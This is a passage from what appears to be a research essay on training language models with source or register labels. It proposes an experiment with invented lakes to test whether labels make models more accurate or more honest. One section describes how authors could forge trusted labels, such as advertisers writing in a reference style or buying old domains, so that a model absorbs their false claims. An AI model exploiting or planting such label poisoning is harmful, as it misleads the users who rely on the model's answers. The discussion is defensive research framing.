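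A chat model might also read a label as part of the user's message. After conditional training, leaving labels out may cause problems too. *Aligning language models with human preferences* suggests that text without labels is unfamiliar to a model trained on labeled text, which would explain some loss of ability.

Developers could add labels to the chat training data, but they would have to choose a label for the assistant's replies. Labeling the replies as reference works would teach the model that reference works chat with users, and a new "assistant" label would have no connection to the reliability of encyclopedias.

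### Forged labels and mixed documents

If a model learns to trust text with a certain label, unreliable authors have a reason to seek that label. When a classifier assigns labels from the wording, an advertiser can get the reference label by writing in a neutral style with citations. The fake papers about bixonimania would probably have been labeled as academic writing. Labels based on web addresses are harder to fake, because changing a page's style doesn't change its address. But people can still publish under a trusted address by editing a wiki or buying an old domain with a good reputation.

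Suppose a tenth of the texts labelled as reference works were disguised advertisements that were right half the time. The label's average reliability would fall only from 90% to 86%. The damage would be much greater on obscure subjects, where an advertisement may be the only text the model has seen on the topic. A trusted label could also make a model absorb the false claims more readily, as the mostly reliable tag did in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments.

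The same problem arises when labels appear only in the prompt. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) studies how fact-checking models respond to source reliability labels, and warns that someone who controls the labels could use them to attack the system. It also argues that these ratings, which people dispute, should not decide a verdict.

Labels can be wrong even when authors are honest, because one domain can contain several registers. Register classifiers can label each page separately, but when a page mixes registers, its labels still apply to the whole page. Labelling each sentence, as Korbak and colleagues did, would suit such pages better, but it would be harder because a single sentence gives a classifier little information.

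The label can also go after the text, so that the model has to predict it from what it has read. *Beyond URLs* found that this could also speed up training. Such a model could judge an article that a user pasted in without its URL. But it would still rely on the wording, so a good imitation could fool it as easily as it fools a classifier.

### An experiment on labels and honesty

A direct test would be to train three versions of a model on the same text: one without labels, one with register labels, and one with those labels shuffled at random among the documents. The labels would need separate categories for fiction, satire, advertising and reference works, and people would have to check a sample of the labels. Each version would need several runs, a cooldown and identical chat training.

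The training text would include invented documents about invented lakes, so the experimenters would control everything the model could know about them. For some lakes, reference works and advertisements would contradict each other about whether the water freezes. For others, the only source on freezing would be an advertisement or a short story. Other documents would describe lakes without ever giving their depth, so the honest answer to a question about depth would be that the model doesn't know.

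The experimenters would then ask every version the same questions with no label, a reference label, an advertising label and an irrelevant label such as "recipe". Mukherjee and colleagues' design, which varies the labels in training and in the prompt separately, would show how much of any effect came from training. There would be three main measurements:

- how often the model's answer agrees with the reference works;
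- how often it gives a definite answer when the documents contain none;
- how often it contradicts its own belief under pressure.

For the last of these, the experimenters could use Ren and colleagues' method, but they should measure the model's belief without a label, because a label might change both what the model appears to believe and what it states.

| Effect of the reference label | Likely interpretation |
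|---|---|
| More answers agree with reference works, but the model also invents more depths | It copies the register's confidence |
| More answers agree with reference works, and nothing else changes | It is more accurate but no more honest |
| The model invents fewer depths and contradicts its beliefs less often | It is more honest |
| The versions without labels or with shuffled labels change just as much | The label works as an ordinary instruction |

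Experimenters could use the same models to test whether labels affect absorption. They would ask unlabelled, indirect questions about claims that had appeared only in stories or advertisements. For example, they might ask whether a village by one of the lakes should buy an icebreaker. To study forged labels, they could give some of the advertisements a reference label during training and check whether this made the model more likely to treat their claims as true.

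With 5,000 questions per condition, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about one percentage point, small enough to detect an effect the size of MeCo's TruthfulQA gain. Models with 1.6 billion parameters might answer too inconsistently to establish what they believe, so larger ones would be better. Gao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took 3,905 GPU hours to train. Three runs of each version at that size would take about 35,000 GPU hours, which is a lot of computing for a university group but little for a large AI company.
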